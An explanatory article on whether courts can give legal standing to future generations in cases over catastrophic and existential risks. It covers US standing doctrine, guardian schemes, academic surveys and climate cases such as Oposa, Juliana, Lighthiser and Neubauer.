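# Legal standing for future generations in lawsuits over catastrophic and existential risks

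## What standing is, and who proposes to extend it to future people

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a particular court. Most legal systems let people sue over a breach of the law only if they have a personal stake in the dispute, usually a harm that the defendant's conduct has caused them or soon will. Future generations, meaning people not yet born when a case begins, have no ordinary way to show such a stake, even when a government's decision today will matter more to them than to anyone now alive.

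The difficulty is greatest for the largest risks. A catastrophic risk is one of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, while an existential risk is one of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Many of the people with the most to lose from either do not exist yet, and nobody would remain to sue after an extinction, so any lawsuit has to come while the harm is still only possible. Climate campaigners have tried to bring cases for future people, and some legal scholars want courts to hear similar claims about engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

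### The test in US federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges have derived the standing requirement from those words. The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior so that projects they fund do not endanger listed species. A 1978 regulation applied that duty to projects abroad, a 1986 regulation ended its application there, and conservation groups sued to restore it. To show harm, they submitted sworn statements from two members who said that American-backed projects threatened animals abroad. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, and Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to see its elephants and leopards on another trip. At a later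 deposition, Skilbred could not say when she would return because Sri Lanka was in a civil war. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not establish an actual or imminent injury, and the groups lost.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion lists what every plaintiff must establish:

- **Injury in fact.** The plaintiff has suffered the invasion of a legally protected interest. The injury must be concrete, must affect the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way", and must be actual or imminent.
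- **Causation.** The injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did, and does not result from the independent action of someone outside the case.
- **Redressability.** A favourable decision would probably relieve the injury.

General allegations are enough at the start of the case, but the plaintiff later needs sworn evidence and, at trial, proof. Under the opinion, standing is also "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who complain that the government has regulated somebody else too little than for people it regulates directly. Most claims against a government over a future catastrophe would be of this harder kind, because they would allege that officials failed to restrain a company or a laboratory.

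### A plaintiff born in 2090

Suppose that in 2026 a federal agency licenses an underground store for toxic waste. Engineers expect the containers to leak in about 2120 and poison a whole region's water. A lawyer immediately sues in federal court on behalf of a woman who will be born in that region in 2090, asking the judge to cancel the licence.

Her claim runs into trouble because she has not yet been injured, and no one can identify her or know that she will live near the store. The lawyer can describe only what is likely to happen to a population. A court would probably treat that as a general grievance, which the U.S. Supreme Court refuses to hear when the relief sought would benefit the plaintiff no more directly than the public at large. An injury ninety-four years away would also be hard to call imminent. The Court conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept", but the requirement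 is meant to screen out speculative injuries, and the harm must be "certainly impending". It does help her that she has not chosen to be exposed to the harm. When the Court complained of injuries "at some indefinite future time", the plaintiffs' own choices would have exposed them, since Kelly and Skilbred could have stayed at home. A woman born beside a leaking store has made no such choice, but her injury is still far in the future. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy research group, points out that even people alive today who may live to 2100 would struggle to prove that an injury then is imminent.

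Causation is less difficult to show, at least for buried waste, because the physical path from the store to the water is short. But the agency only issued the licence. An operator will fill the store, and over the following decades owners, inspectors and legislatures will maintain it, neglect it or move its contents. Under *Lujan*, a judge may not presume to predict the free choices of these independent actors, so the plaintiff has to bring evidence of what they will do. That burden would be much heavier for a technology whose dangers depend on how thousands of people use it.

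Redressability fails for a related reason. If the judge cancels the licence, the waste may go to a worse site, or another administration may grant the same licence in 2040. The conservation groups in *Lujan* faced this objection about funding for foreign projects. The funding agencies were not parties to the case, so an order against the Secretary might not have bound them, and the American aid agency was paying less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project. Only four of the nine Justices joined that part of the opinion, so their application of the requirement carries less authority than the requirement itself, which had a majority. The requirement has since been a serious obstacle in climate litigation, including for the young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* in 2020.

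Procedural rights and citizen-suit laws offer only limited ways around the test. The U.S. Supreme Court relaxes the requirements of immediacy and redressability for someone who enforces a procedure designed to protect their own concrete interest. A person who lives beside the site of a proposed dam may sue because an agency prepared no environmental impact statement, even if the dam is many years from completion and the statement might change nothing. This is about as far as *Lujan* goes in allowing suits over distant harm. A living neighbour of the waste store could rely on it, but the woman born in 2090 could not, because she has no home there yet. The Endangered Species Act already allowed "any person" to sue over violations, but the Court held that this could not give standing to people without a concrete injury. A federal statute that let anyone sue for future generations would probably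 fail for the same reason. A guardian ad litem, a person appointed to represent in one case someone unable to speak for themselves, could speak for her but would not supply the missing injury.

All of this is federal doctrine. Article III does not bind US state courts, which follow their own constitutions and precedents and can grant standing more readily. Rules abroad vary widely. The Environmental Law Institute, a US research organisation, cites United Nations reviews of climate litigation that describe standing as a central issue in the United States and a lesser barrier in developing countries. Critics describe the rules of the Court of Justice of the European Union as strict.

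Sources disagree about whether any court has granted standing to future generations. The institute counts "a handful", among them the Philippine Supreme Court in *Minors Oposa* (1993). Riley Harris, who summarized research on the subject, states that future generations have never been allowed to sue. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as granting standing. Living children brought the Philippine case and claimed to speak for the unborn as well as themselves, and one can accept that claim without thinking that the unborn became parties to the case.

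### The Legal Priorities Project

The Philippine case also shows that the idea of standing for future people is older than the Legal Priorities Project, the group now often associated with it. The project grew out of a student circle at Harvard Law School interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, its launch announcement of August 2020, dates the idea for the project to autumn 2018 and describes a research group that wanted to direct legal scholarship to the world's most pressing problems. For the time being, the founders took this to mean protecting future generations. They drew on longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well.

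The project published its research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*, in January 2021. In it, Winter, Schuett and colleagues argue that working out which problems legal research should tackle first is important and neglected. They propose projects on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research (research about research), and list space governance and animal law as areas for later work. Institutional design is the closest heading to standing, but neither the agenda's abstract nor its outline names a reform of standing or a scheme for representing future people in court. The project's members did contribute evidence about opinion and about constitutions.

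The organisation later came to regard AI as the most important legal challenge of the time, dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), as it recounts in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Its description of its three current teams does not mention standing for future people. For 2026, it emphasises "radical optionality", its term for policies that keep choices open while the course of AI remains uncertain (LawAI, 2026).

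### What legal academics and the public think

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, two of the project's founders, surveyed legal academics for its first working paper, *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). In all, 516 people at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world responded. According to Harris, 88.6% of them were professors and 80.4% described themselves as at least somewhat liberal; 9.3% came from Asia and 5.2% from Africa. Neither Harris nor the Environmental Law Institute gives a response rate. This matters because academics who already cared about future people may have been more likely to reply.

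On standing, the survey asked whether existing doctrine offers a reasonable legal basis for letting various groups bring a lawsuit. The institute reports that 68% of respondents thought it did for people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% for people living later than that. These figures include respondents who only leaned towards that view. Martínez and Winter (2021) explain in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a companion study of the American public, that both surveys counted "accept" and "lean towards" together as endorsement.

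The companion study surveyed 1,061 US adults on a different question: which groups should be able to sue in at least some cases. The table shows its results beside the institute's figures for the academics.

| Group | Legal academics who see a reasonable legal basis for standing | US adults who think the group should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 99% | 90.6% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 90% | 71.3% |
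| The environment | 74% | 60.5% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% | 43.8% |
| Non-human animals | 59% | 47.7% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% | 41.4% |

The Environmental Law Institute infers from the academics' answers that lawsuits for future generations might have growing success. That reads too much into the answers. A reasonable legal basis is an argument that a competent lawyer could credibly make, and Harris notes that there may be an equally reasonable argument on the other side. The respondents also worked under different legal systems, so the 68% doesn't measure what American specialists think about Article III, and none of them was answering as a judge deciding a case.

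*The Court Continues to Confuse Standing*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, argues that judges can easily bend the requirements of injury, causation and redressability depending on whether they want to reach the merits, and adds that law professors have been saying so for decades. If that is right, a professor can conclude in good faith that future people meet these requirements, while a judge can apply the same requirements to deny them standing.

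Harris reports that, of the constitutional mechanisms listed in the survey, the academics had the most confidence in explicit standing for future generations and a rule that 1% of national income go to protection against existential risk. The differences between the options were small. Of the academics, 84% agreed that law could predictably affect the long-term future in the field of climate change, compared with 65% for synthetic biology and 56% for AI.

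In Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Martínez and Winter use the two surveys to argue that the answer is yes. They rely mainly on respondents' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much the legal system protects each group's welfare and how much it should. Both experts and laypeople wanted two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law now gives. American adults put the present level at about 25 and the right level at 63. Yet fewer than half of those adults endorsed letting the same future people sue, so support for protection does not reliably indicate support for standing. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), a later survey of 2,938 laypeople in ten countries, found wide support for giving standing to at least some future people, which suggests that the American result may not hold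 everywhere.

### Why a place in the constitution is seldom a right to sue

Many national constitutions already mention future generations. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) reviewed all written national constitutions, past and present, and found that 81 of the 196 in force in 2021 (41%) mentioned future generations, though some summaries of their work say about a third. According to Verfassungsblog, 62% of the mentions concern the environment and 35% concern natural resources, with some overlap, while 22% are not tied to a theme.

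A mention of future generations may create a subjective right, which its holder can enforce in court, or an objective duty, which the law places on the state without giving any particular person a right to enforce it. Article 20a of the German constitution creates an objective duty. It directs the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with its responsibility to future generations in mind, but gives nobody a claim of their own, which mattered when the German Constitutional Court decided the *Neubauer* climate case in 2021. Clauses in preambles and statements of national goals are usually weaker still, and a government can fall short of such a clause for years without anyone being entitled to take it to court.

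This helps explain a common complaint about these provisions. *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) reports that a record number of constitutions and treaties take account of the future, but that their promises remain unfulfilled. Harris goes further and writes that even strong constitutional protections go unenforced, which is usually true, though *Neubauer* is an exception.

Redrafting the clauses as rights might not be enough. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, argues that future generations cannot hold rights in the present because the category is too vague and uncertain for a court to say who holds the rights or how far they extend. This objection is strong against a subjective right, which needs a holder, but much weaker against an objective duty. A court can find that a state has failed to protect a river without knowing who will drink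 from it in 2120, but only if somebody alive has the power to bring the case.

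## How a court could hear people who do not yet exist

### Guardians for unborn heirs

Courts already appoint lawyers for people who do not exist yet, mostly in disputes over inherited property. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, describes a typical case in *Does the Future Have Standing?* (Legal Planet, 2019). A will leaves wooded land to John Doe for his lifetime and then to whichever of his descendants are alive when he dies. Doe is young and has no grandchildren. If he logs the land, he gets money now and his descendants get a less valuable property. Because his interests conflict with theirs, a court can appoint a guardian ad litem to represent them in a lawsuit over the logging.

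Section 373.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court appoint a suitable person as guardian for people "not in being" who may later have an interest in property affected by a lawsuit. The guardian can oppose a sale or settlement that would cost these future people money, and the judgment binds them once they are born. Courts use the section only where present and future beneficiaries have conflicting interests.

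Farber sees the same conflict in climate policy, where people born later have far more at stake than people alive now. In a 2016 Legal Planet post, *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations*, he pointed to coastal land that climate change may destroy and water rights it could make worthless. Future Californians arguably have an interest in both, so a judge could appoint a guardian for them in a suit that affects either. He admitted this might stretch the statute too far. Three years later, he thought its wording was broad enough for climate litigation, but he still called such an appointment novel.

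Even on his reading, the statute applies only to a pending action, so someone else must already have sued. It also protects only property. Doe's descendants have an interest because a will names them as a class, but most people born in California in 2090 will inherit no coastal land. Section 373.5 does not cover the loss of a future person's life in an epidemic.

### Representatives for future asbestos claimants

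US bankruptcy law has a version of the guardian for cases of mass harm. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. A bankrupt manufacturer that paid everyone now ill could have nothing left for people who fall ill in thirty years, many of whom do not know they are at risk. In the 1980s the court handling the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, a large asbestos producer, appointed a lawyer to represent these future claimants. Congress wrote the practice into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. Under section 524(g), a company can move its future asbestos claims to a trust only if the court appoints a representative for the people who may bring them.

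The company usually proposes a candidate. Present claimants vote on the plan, which needs the support of 75% of those voting. Future claimants have no vote, so their representative negotiates how much money goes into the trust and how it is paid out, and can object in court. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why the two groups need separate representation when it rejected an asbestos settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). People who are already ill want generous payments at once, while people who have been exposed but are not yet ill need a fund that will last. A representative cannot guarantee such a fund. The Manville trust opened in 1988, nearly ran out of cash within about two years, and later paid claimants a small fraction of what their claims were worth.

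Representing future asbestos claimants is still much easier than representing posterity. Most of these claimants are alive, and their exposure has already happened. Statisticians can estimate how many will fall ill, and they all want money. The company also wants to bring them into the case to protect itself from their claims. An agency that licenses a dangerous plant has no such reason to want future people in court.

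### Ekeli's guardians for posterity

In *The principle of liberty and legal representation of posterity* (2006), the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes letting national and international courts appoint guardians for future generations. People who care about posterity could apply for a guardian, but only for a dispute that a court can resolve by applying the law. The guardian would then have standing to start a case. Ekeli defends this scheme, and certain other legal protections for the basic needs of future people, on the basis of a principle of liberty.

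Under this scheme, a group worried about the toxic-waste store that will leak in 2120 could ask a judge to appoint a guardian. The guardian could sue to cancel the store's licence if some law limited what the agency may license. A US federal court would still dismiss the suit for lack of the injury that the Constitution requires, but a country without that constitutional requirement could adopt the scheme by statute.

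Ekeli concedes that it is difficult to represent both near and distant generations, whose interests in the waste may conflict. Storing it near the surface allows the next few generations to inspect and repair the containers. Burying it deep underground may be better for people in the year 3000, who could have forgotten it is there. A single guardian would have to choose between these interests. The judge would also have to choose the guardian, and that choice might largely decide the case, since both opponents of nuclear power and people who regard reactors as the best protection against climate change could apply to represent future generations.

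### Children who sue for later generations

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a Philippine case also known as *Minors Oposa*, living plaintiffs took on the guardian's role themselves. Children from across the country asked the courts to order the environment secretary to cancel all existing timber licences and issue no new ones. According to 1989 government data, about 800,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained, while 92 companies held licences covering 3.9 million hectares. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Philippine Supreme Court revived it and held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations. The court relied on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on responsibility between generations. It reasoned that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also performing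 their duty to preserve that right for those who come later.

The children had rights of their own, so they could probably have sued without mentioning the unborn. The ruling also did little for the forests, since the court cancelled no licences and sent the case back to the trial court, where it went no further. Antonio Oposa Jr., the children's lawyer, has acknowledged that the case is hardly known among Philippine lawyers, although international lawyers cite it constantly. The ruling's defenders answer that a judgment can also be valuable for advancing the law. They have some support, because in 2010 the Philippine Supreme Court adopted procedural rules for environmental cases that let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of others, including unborn generations.

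A judge of that court, Marvic Leonen, has argued against going so far. In a separate opinion in *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), which concerned a US Navy ship that ran aground on a protected reef, he wrote that nobody can determine what future generations' true interests are, and warned that suits in their name could prevent people who took no part in the case from raising their own arguments. In property cases, a guardian's purpose is to bind the unborn, so that a family can sell land without fear of later claims. If a weak climate case could bind them in the same way, they might be better off with no representative.

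American plaintiffs can raise the interests of future people indirectly. If a coal plant aggravates someone's asthma, that present harm gives them standing, and Farber notes that they can then argue that a regulation favouring the plant failed to account properly for future damage. But nobody in the courtroom officially represents future people, which he thinks obscures what is at stake.

### Protection without a new party

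Future people could also benefit from a case without becoming parties to it. The most modest suggestion is to let organisations speaking for future generations submit amicus briefs, which are written arguments from outsiders to a case. Peter Lawrence, a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania, suggests that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, could have changed its procedure to accept such briefs for its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (Lawrence, 2026) also criticises the court for avoiding the UN General Assembly's question of whether states owe duties to future generations. An amicus brief requires no standing, but its author cannot start a case or appeal, and the judges may ignore it.

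Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter propose a rule for cases in which the law supplies several equally acceptable answers (*In Dubio Pro Futura*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). The court would choose the answer most favourable to humanity's long-term interests, which include averting catastrophic and existential risks. They model this on existing rules in criminal law, such as the German rule that courts must find for the defendant if the facts remain in doubt and the US rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The new rule would apply only after every other rule had failed to settle the matter, and it would not give future people any rights.

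A litigant who loses because of the tie-break may feel cheated. Bublitz and Winter reply that the law never entitled that party to win, only to receive one of the acceptable answers. They add that something outside the law has to break such ties anyway, and cite studies suggesting that judges' politics and even the time of day affect decisions. Their reply is persuasive if everyone can recognise a tie. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that ties exist, and a judge eager to protect the future might find them too often. Judges would also need to know which answer favours humanity. Bublitz and Winter suggest that an expert council could eventually advise them, and that for now judges should follow bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

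In *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Daniel Bertram argues that courts should generally leave the distant future to elected legislators and governments, which are usually better placed to speculate about remote events. He thinks a court may legitimately rule, however, when a case involves a credible threat to future people's democratic choice, meaning their basic political rights or the institutions through which they govern themselves. His examples are severe climate change and some uses of advanced AI. Plaintiffs would need only plausible initial evidence to pass this test, but probably stronger evidence to win. Bertram rejects a wider test, drawn from the legal scholar Bridget Lewis, that would let courts act whenever today's conduct has power or control over future rights, because almost any government decision could meet it.

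Suppose an agency licenses a laboratory to modify influenza viruses for ten years, and a neighbour sues. The law requires the agency to assess "foreseeable harm". One reading covers only accidents during those ten years, while the other also covers the viruses that remain in the laboratory's freezers afterwards. The text and the precedents support both readings equally.

If the neighbour's case rests on the freezers, the court would apply Bertram's test first. He doubts that even a government's blatant failure to prepare for pandemics would justify a court in stepping in, so the risk of an ordinary outbreak would probably not be enough. Credible evidence that an escaped virus could bring down elected government might be enough. If the court hears the case and finds the two readings equally well supported, it would adopt the longer view under Bublitz and Winter's rule, and the agency would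 have to redo its assessment. Neither proposal gives the neighbour standing, so she still needs to establish her own. Bertram's test is uncomfortable here because it could exclude an outbreak that killed millions but left parliament working, though he allows that courts might need other criteria as well.

### The non-identity problem

A guardian for future generations has to know whom they represent. Nolan (2024), in *Children and Future Generations' Rights before the Courts*, attributes several of the difficulties that litigators and judges face to the lack of a clear definition of future generations in international human rights law. A definition could settle whether future generations include a child born the day after a case begins, but a philosophical difficulty would remain.

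Large policies change who is born. If a country replaces its coal mines with reactors, people take different jobs, move to different towns and have children with different partners or at different times. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. A woman whose town floods in 2190 because the country kept burning coal could not say that coal made her worse off, as long as her life is still worth living, because without it she would never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It threatens any lawsuit that defines harm as leaving a particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Claims over extinction raise a different problem, since the people concerned would never exist.

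Lawyers can reply that the ward is a class. Edith Brown Weiss, whose book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) shaped much of this field, treats generations as groups that hold rights in relation to one another, so it does not matter which individuals make up the group. Paul Barresi objected that a theory consistent with Western legal traditions has to focus on fairness within a generation and on individual rights. In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, Brown Weiss answers that fairness between generations is consistent with those traditions.

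Property law gives her some support. Suppose John Doe sells his timber, uses the money to move to another city and meets the mother of his children there. His descendants owe their existence to the logging, yet no sensible judge would dismiss their guardian's case for that reason. The will gives the land to whoever fits its description, and the guardian protects that gift. An objective duty to protect a river avoids the non-identity problem in the same way, and Pinto e Netto would rely on such duties alone. The problem remains a serious obstacle in US federal courts, which look for an injury to a particular plaintiff.

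### A client who cannot give instructions

Future people cannot tell a lawyer what to aim for or dismiss one who does not listen, as an ordinary client can. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied how lawyers who work on existential risk deal with this. He interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project from the inside. One interviewee remarked that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel".

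Some of the project's members denied that they represented future people. They argued that representation implies a duty of loyalty to someone, which seemed impossible if that person cannot communicate. One member preferred the term "internal accountability", which rests on the integrity of the advocates' own moral reasoning. Others worried that answering only to an abstract and distant population could lead to biased, self-interested decisions. To guard against this, they compared their spending with what it could do for people alive now. For example, the $5,000 for an event about the future might instead have saved a child from a preventable illness. This comparison is a useful check, but nobody outside the group enforces it.

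Bliss's interviewees gave two main answers when asked how they could know what future people would want. They said that future people will have basic needs, such as survival and a minimum of well-being, and that they will want to keep their options open, so people today should avoid irreversible harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Minimum Principle* offers a legal form of the first answer. Human rights guarantee the minimum people need to live as free citizens. Every generation needs that minimum, so a representative can defend it without anyone's authorisation.

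These answers work well for a guardian who opposes something that would make a region uninhabitable. They help much less when both sides can appeal to basic needs. A new reactor would cut emissions but leave waste behind, and a guardian who fought its licence would have to guess whether the people of 2190 would mind the waste more than the extra emissions. Court supervision would solve only part of the problem, because a judge can replace a guardian who is lazy or has a conflict of interest but does not know the ward's wishes either.

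Living plaintiffs can instruct their lawyers, but they may want a quick settlement while the lawyers want a precedent, a conflict civil rights lawyers know well. Bliss's interviewees expected the same conflict in their own planned litigation, where the main benefit might come long after the client's death. An internal report of the project warned against overriding plaintiffs' interests the way some civil rights lawyers had.

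### Whether future people distract from living ones

Stephen Humphreys, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, objects to the whole approach. In *Against future generations*, he examines how climate debate uses ideas of sacrifice and legacy, scenarios of the future, and discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later costs and benefits. He concludes that appeals to future generations blur important distinctions. He argues that by appearing to accept responsibility for an abstract future, governments avoid urgent responsibilities to living people.

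Two replies to Humphreys appeared in the same journal in 2023. In *In Defence of Future Generations*, Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla use indigenous law and environmental case law to show that thinking about generations is broader and more varied than Humphreys suggests. They believe such thinking can help reshape international law around justice if it continues to reflect the experience of frontline communities. Lawrence wrote the other reply, and Humphreys answered both in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

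Lawrence has since suggested that the ICJ may have said little about future generations because it feared appearing to favour rich countries over poor ones. As evidence that a court can consider both present and future generations, he cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which stated in its July 2025 climate opinion that climate measures should avoid disproportionate burdens on either. That court left unclear whether anyone could bring it a claim on behalf of future people.

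The force of Humphreys's objection depends on what a representative asks for. The children in *Oposa* wanted the same forests for themselves and their descendants, so their appeal to the unborn took nothing from the living. A guardian who asked a court to stop a poor country from building cheap coal plants would be asking people without reliable electricity to make sacrifices to protect others. Bliss found that some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk partly because the proposals seemed to divert attention from their own people's problems. A member of the Legal Priorities Project who taught about 60 law students in Nairobi said that some at first found the focus on the far future "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end of the eleven-week programme, according to his survey, they rated people in the far future as the cause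 deserving most concern. His survey of his own students is weak evidence that the objection can be overcome.

Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that the idea of future generations in international environmental law reflects only some humans and excludes other species. If she is right, a guardian appointed for all future generations could end up defending the descendants of people who already have the most influence. The group that Bliss studied was aware of a similar problem in the wider movement, where white men and people from the Global North were overrepresented.

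## What courts decided in the climate cases

### Juliana v. United States

In 2015, 21 children and young adults sued the US federal government in Oregon, together with an environmental organisation and a plaintiff called "Future Generations", for whom the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian. They complained that officials had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. They argued that the Fifth Amendment, which protects life, liberty and property, includes a right to a climate capable of sustaining human life. They asked the court to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and reduce the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. The trial judge, Ann Aiken, accepted that such a right exists, but the government appealed before she could hold a trial.

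In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to order the trial judge to dismiss the case. All three appeals judges nevertheless agreed that the plaintiffs had shown enough on injury and causation to go to trial. One plaintiff, Jaime B., said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home and relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Another, Levi D., had evacuated his coastal home several times because of flooding. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote for the majority that a widely shared injury can still be personal.

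One plaintiff with a concrete injury is enough to meet the injury requirement, so the judges did not have to decide whether Future Generations had been injured. Hurwitz mentioned their representative when he listed the parties, but his reasoning on standing relied only on the living plaintiffs. *Juliana* therefore did not decide whether the unborn have standing.

On causation, Hurwitz relied on the scale of the government's involvement. The United States produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and about 15% at the time of the ruling. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission to operate.

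The plaintiffs lost on redressability. Hurwitz doubted that an order would help them much, because their own experts thought that ending federal leases and subsidies would not be enough without transforming the whole energy system. But he rested the decision on a court's lack of power to make such an order, because any effective plan would involve choices, such as how much to spend on public transport, that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

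### Judge Staton's dissent

Judge Josephine Staton compared the government's conduct to shutting down the only defences against an approaching asteroid. She argued that the Constitution contains a "perpetuity principle", which forbids the government from wilfully destroying the nation. She based it on the framers' aim of preserving the Union, the preamble's promise to secure liberty for "our Posterity", and Abraham Lincoln's argument that no government provides for its own termination. The principle would apply only when a threat to the country's existence is approaching a point of no return and the government helped cause it. Ordinary pollution, even when it kills many people, would remain a matter for elected officials.

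This definition also made redress easier to show. If the injury is passing the point of no return, an order that only postpones that point still gives the plaintiffs some redress. Staton relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a state challenge the refusal of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate car emissions, although regulation could only have slowed global warming. Hurwitz answered that Massachusetts was a sovereign state enforcing a procedural right, and that courts relax the test for redress when such rights are at stake.

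He also doubted that anyone would have standing to enforce Staton's principle. The collapse of the republic would injure all citizens equally, he wrote, so it would not be the particular injury that Article III requires. Under this reasoning, someone whose house flooded could sue, but perhaps nobody could sue over the end of the country. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that the number of people an injury affects does not matter for standing. The majority did not need this passage to decide the case, but a court could easily apply it to a lawsuit over an existential risk.

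### The end of Juliana and the suits that followed

The plaintiffs then dropped their request for a plan and, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia, asked only for a declaration that the government's energy policies violated their rights. Aiken let them continue, but in May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case. University College Cork's summary of the litigation, *Juliana v. US*, explains that she had relied on a recent U.S. Supreme Court decision which, in the appeals judges' view, had not changed the law on this kind of relief. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Petition for Certiorari* (2025) by Our Children's Trust, the non-profit law firm behind the suit. By then, the Justice Department had defended the government under three presidents.

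The firm's next major federal case was narrower. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 children and young adults challenged three executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025 to expand fossil fuel production, but this time the lawyers did not name future generations as a plaintiff. Judge Dana Christensen heard two days of argument in Montana in September 2025 and then dismissed the case "reluctantly", as Drew (2026) reports in *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders*. He found that the orders contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries, according to Public Justice's *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a summary from the plaintiffs' side.

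In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, decided on 2 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the trial judge, Christensen, about causation. The appeals judges left open whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury, but held that nobody could know whether agencies would act because of the executive orders or would have taken the same steps anyway under other laws. For the same reason, blocking the orders might change nothing. They also thought that enforcing an injunction against the orders would put one trial judge in charge of national energy policy. Christensen had predicted that he and the parties would be holding hearings for the rest of their lives.

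On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and no judge wanted the full bench to take it up, as Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*. The June decision is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent. The Ninth Circuit's published April ruling in *G.B. v. USEPA* (2026) matters more. Eighteen young plaintiffs challenged the government's use of discounting. They argued that discounting values the present above the future and leads agencies to regulate greenhouse gases too weakly, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Genesis B. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges found no viable injury from discrimination and held that the plaintiffs could not trace their environmental harms to the discounting, so even living plaintiffs could not get a ruling on whether discounting is constitutional.

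American climate plaintiffs now face a difficult choice about how much to challenge. The *Juliana* majority accepted causation because the plaintiffs blamed 50 years of federal policy. It distinguished an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit had held that five oil refineries' effect on the climate was too small to detect. A narrow suit may therefore concern too little pollution to show causation, while a broad one seeks more than judges think they can order.

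Our Children's Trust is now looking for a target between the two. On 16 November 2026, 21 petitioners aged 1 to 27 asked a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to overturn the EPA's repeal of most limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Sixteen of them had been plaintiffs in *Lighthiser*. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) quotes the firm's estimate that the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than all of California's energy use produces. If the judges accept that figure, the comparison with five refineries should not hurt the petitioners' case. The court has not yet ruled.

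### Neubauer and the carbon budget

The German Constitutional Court treated a future harm as a present one in *Neubauer v. Germany*, decided on 24 March 2021. Most of the complainants were young people living in Germany. They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below the 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits for each part of the economy. For the years after 2030, the Act only required the government to set further limits in 2025.

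The court began with the fact that the temperature depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long. Any limit on warming therefore implies a fixed budget. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts, had estimated Germany's share from 2020 onwards at 6.7 billion tonnes, assuming a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The yearly limits in the Act allowed about 6 billion tonnes by 2030, leaving less than 1 billion for all later years. At the rate permitted for 2030, Germany would use that up in roughly two years.

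The court read Article 20a as a duty to protect the climate that gains weight as warming gets worse. So once the carbon budget was nearly gone, a future government could justify, and might have to impose, very severe restrictions on anything that emits carbon dioxide. Almost everything people do still involves such emissions, from heating a home to travelling to work. A complainant aged 20 in 2021 would be about 30 when the restrictions began.

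She could not wait until then to sue, because a court in 2031 could not undo the earlier emissions. The judges therefore held that the generous limits before 2030 already affected her freedom. Koistinen (2025), in *Litigating for the Future*, quotes their term, an "advance interference-like effect" on fundamental rights. An interference with freedom has to be proportionate, and parliament had done too little to spread the burden over time. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. It did not strike down the 2030 target, because the carbon budget estimate was too uncertain, and it did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change.

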